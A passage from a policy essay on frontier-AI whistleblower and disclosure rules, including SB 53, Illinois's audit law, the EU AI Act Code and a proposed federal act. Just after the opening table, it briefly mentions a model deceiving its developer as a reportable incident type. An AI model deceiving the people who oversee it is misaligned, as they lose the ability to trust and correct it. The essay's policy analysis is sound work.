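|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days | Quietly dropping a promised safety step | Promising little in the first place |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Hiding a bad result from the public | Testing less, or redacting the details |
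| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Keeping a dangerous unreleased model among a few insiders | Assessing fewer risks |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Staying silent about an accident for months | Staying silent about a near miss |
| Have no rule or contract that stops covered employees from making protected reports | Buying silence | Telling those employees less |
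| Pass internal reports to directors every quarter | Burying a written report | Settling a concern aloud before anyone files it |

These definitions leave a large gap for near misses, which is when a warning does the most good. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, caused no known injuries. OpenAI would have had to report it only if it involved deceiving the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and the evaluation had not been designed to provoke such behaviour.

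The first row of the table involves a problem that Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI raised before SB 53 passed. Their *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) advised California not to limit protection to cases where a company had broken its own policy, because companies would then avoid adopting strong policies. SB 53 doesn't have that limit, but it makes the framework binding, so a company that promises ten tests gives its staff ten more things to report than a company that promises none. The statute lists ten topics that the framework has to address, which limits how empty it can be, but the company decides how strict to be on each.

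One rule could lead managers to tell their staff more. An employee who knows of an incident and believes the company has failed to report it can report it to the Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies therefore have a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody reports it again. This reason applies only to employees who already know about the incident.

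Outside auditors don't depend on a company's employees coming forward. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026 and was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, an auditor will check every year whether each large developer has followed its framework, and the developer must hand over whatever the audit reasonably needs. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and the reasons for it. A developer that keeps no records will struggle to show that it complied. But the audit covers only procedure, so a company with a dangerous model could still pass.

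*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has set an earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

The Illinois law may also protect employees who go to the press. METR points out that one of the law's provisions bars retaliation for disclosing a breach in good faith and does not specify who may receive the disclosure.

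### European rules on access and documents

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models. A Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

The Code addresses compartmentalisation more directly than SB 53 does. According to METR's summary, companies commit to give the people responsible for overseeing and monitoring serious risks appropriate access to information. They also commit to let staff challenge decisions about risk, and to give outside evaluators adequate information, with at least 20 business days of access recommended before a release. A company that kept its safety team off the access list for a new design would struggle to reconcile that with the Code. But "appropriate" is flexible,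 and the access commitment covers only people with formal responsibility for risk, which a company could again give to fewer people.

The Code also makes companies put their reasoning in writing. Before releasing a model in the EU, a company has to send the European AI Office a report describing the model's architecture and capabilities, the risks it identified, the safeguards, and any work by outside evaluators. The report must also justify accepting the remaining risks. After a serious incident, the company has to explain the root cause and the chain of events, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Even if managers decided to accept a risk in conversation, the company still has to write down a reason, which the AI Office can compare with what an employee says later. However, managers can leave out the objections they overruled.

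Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Before then, confidentiality was their main safeguard, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who work with a model's provider can report breaches through the AI Office's online tool. The office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, by which time the company may have released another model.

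Regulators will depend heavily on insiders to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the public can't use the ordinary complaint form for these breaches.

The directive covers only breaches of law. This limit matters less than it does in California, because the AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger will often be a breach. A bigger limitation is that the directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts are under EU law, while most of the people who build frontier models work in California. National laws also vary. A 2024 European Commission report, cited by artificialintelligenceact.eu, found that several member states needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

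### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced by Senator Grassley, would protect more people than SB 53. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers contractors as well as every employee. But it protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove this phrase. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could cite any response, however superficial, in its defence.

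They are probably right that the phrase would weaken early cases. But it might also help by giving managers a reason to record what the company knew and did, though they might write those records mainly for a future judge, since the company would need them to prove it responded appropriately.

The bill also protects employees who report that weak security could let someone steal an advanced model, whether or not the company has broken any law. If the company responds by restricting access, as some OpenAI employees had wanted, the bill could make it more compartmentalised even though its managers are acting in good faith.

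The bill prevents an employee from signing away the right to report and voids agreements that force disputes into arbitration, which is usually private. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, welcome this because the fear of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose. But the bill doesn't forbid companies from writing such agreements. Sayidali and colleagues want a rule like the SEC's, under which the agreement is itself a violation. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are.

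SB 53 forbids agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But Luskin says the law permits arbitration, so an employee and a company could settle a serious safety dispute in California without the public learning about it.

The two laws also differ on penalties. The bill includes no fine for retaliation, but the company has to compensate the employee. California can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, on top of whatever the employee wins in court. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $100 million, or 10,000 times California's. Johnson and colleagues found that protection reduced workplace injuries more where employers stood to lose more, which supports a larger fine.

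Congress has not passed the bill. Twenty-two groups backed it in a letter to the responsible Senate committee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers.

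Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would rely less on employees. Under this draft bill from three House members, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Managers would find it much harder to hide a model's capabilities from them. Little Harbor had similar access to the Millstone nuclear station. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three new bills on frontier AI, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

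### Records, and concerns raised as part of the job

SB 53 does not require a company to record who decided to release a model, what they knew or who objected. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments before a release, but the statute doesn't require minutes of the review. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years. This rule covers only what is already written down, and failing to keep the text is not on the list of violations that carry the $1 million penalty.

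A stronger rule could require a named manager to sign a short record before each major release, listing the known risks, the tests, any objections from safety staff, and the reason for going ahead. Valukas could not identify who made the decisions in the General Motors committees that considered fixes for the ignition switch, and a signed record would have included a manager's name. The Federal Reserve's policymakers prepared better but asked fewer questions once they knew their words would be published, so it may be better to record the decision and the objections than the whole discussion.

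Companies will also write more candidly if they don't expect the record to become public. California already exempts the quarterly summaries of internal risks from its public records law, and legislators could treat release records the same way. The exemption wouldn't keep the records from being used in a lawsuit, which is what General Motors, Google and Meta worried about most.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. SB 53 penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Neither provision punishes a manager who avoids writing anything down. Harsher penalties for deletion could encourage managers to make decisions verbally, unless the law also requires them to keep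 a record.

Safety researchers face a further uncertainty because finding problems is their job. A company might argue that a researcher who sent a manager an alarming test result was doing ordinary work, not blowing the whistle. That argument fails for breaches of law, because California's general statute applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's duties. SB 53 doesn't repeat that wording for dangers that break no law. A court should probably protect such reports anyway, because the statute defines covered employees as people whose job is to deal with these risks and expressly protects reports to their managers. Adding one sentence to SB 53 would settle the matter. Without it, a researcher can't be sure that a routine warning is protected, and may hesitate to put it in writing.

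### Company policies and use so far

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, rated seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal process but not to publish the policy behind it. Signatories of the European Code have to inform their workers about their policy every year, but this duty doesn't require them to make it public.

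Publication would let outsiders check who receives the reports. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may not trust a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive they might need to report. SB 53 requires only that the process be "reasonable". Even a good written policy is little evidence of what happens in practice, as Soltes found when he sent test inquiries to company hotlines.

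Outsiders can learn little about how employees have used SB 53, because their reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send legislators an anonymised summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, and the state's emergency office must do the same for safety incidents. The law covers so few companies that the first summary may contain only a handful of employee reports. It will also leave out concerns that employees raised only within their companies, so a low number will be weak evidence that the companies are safe.
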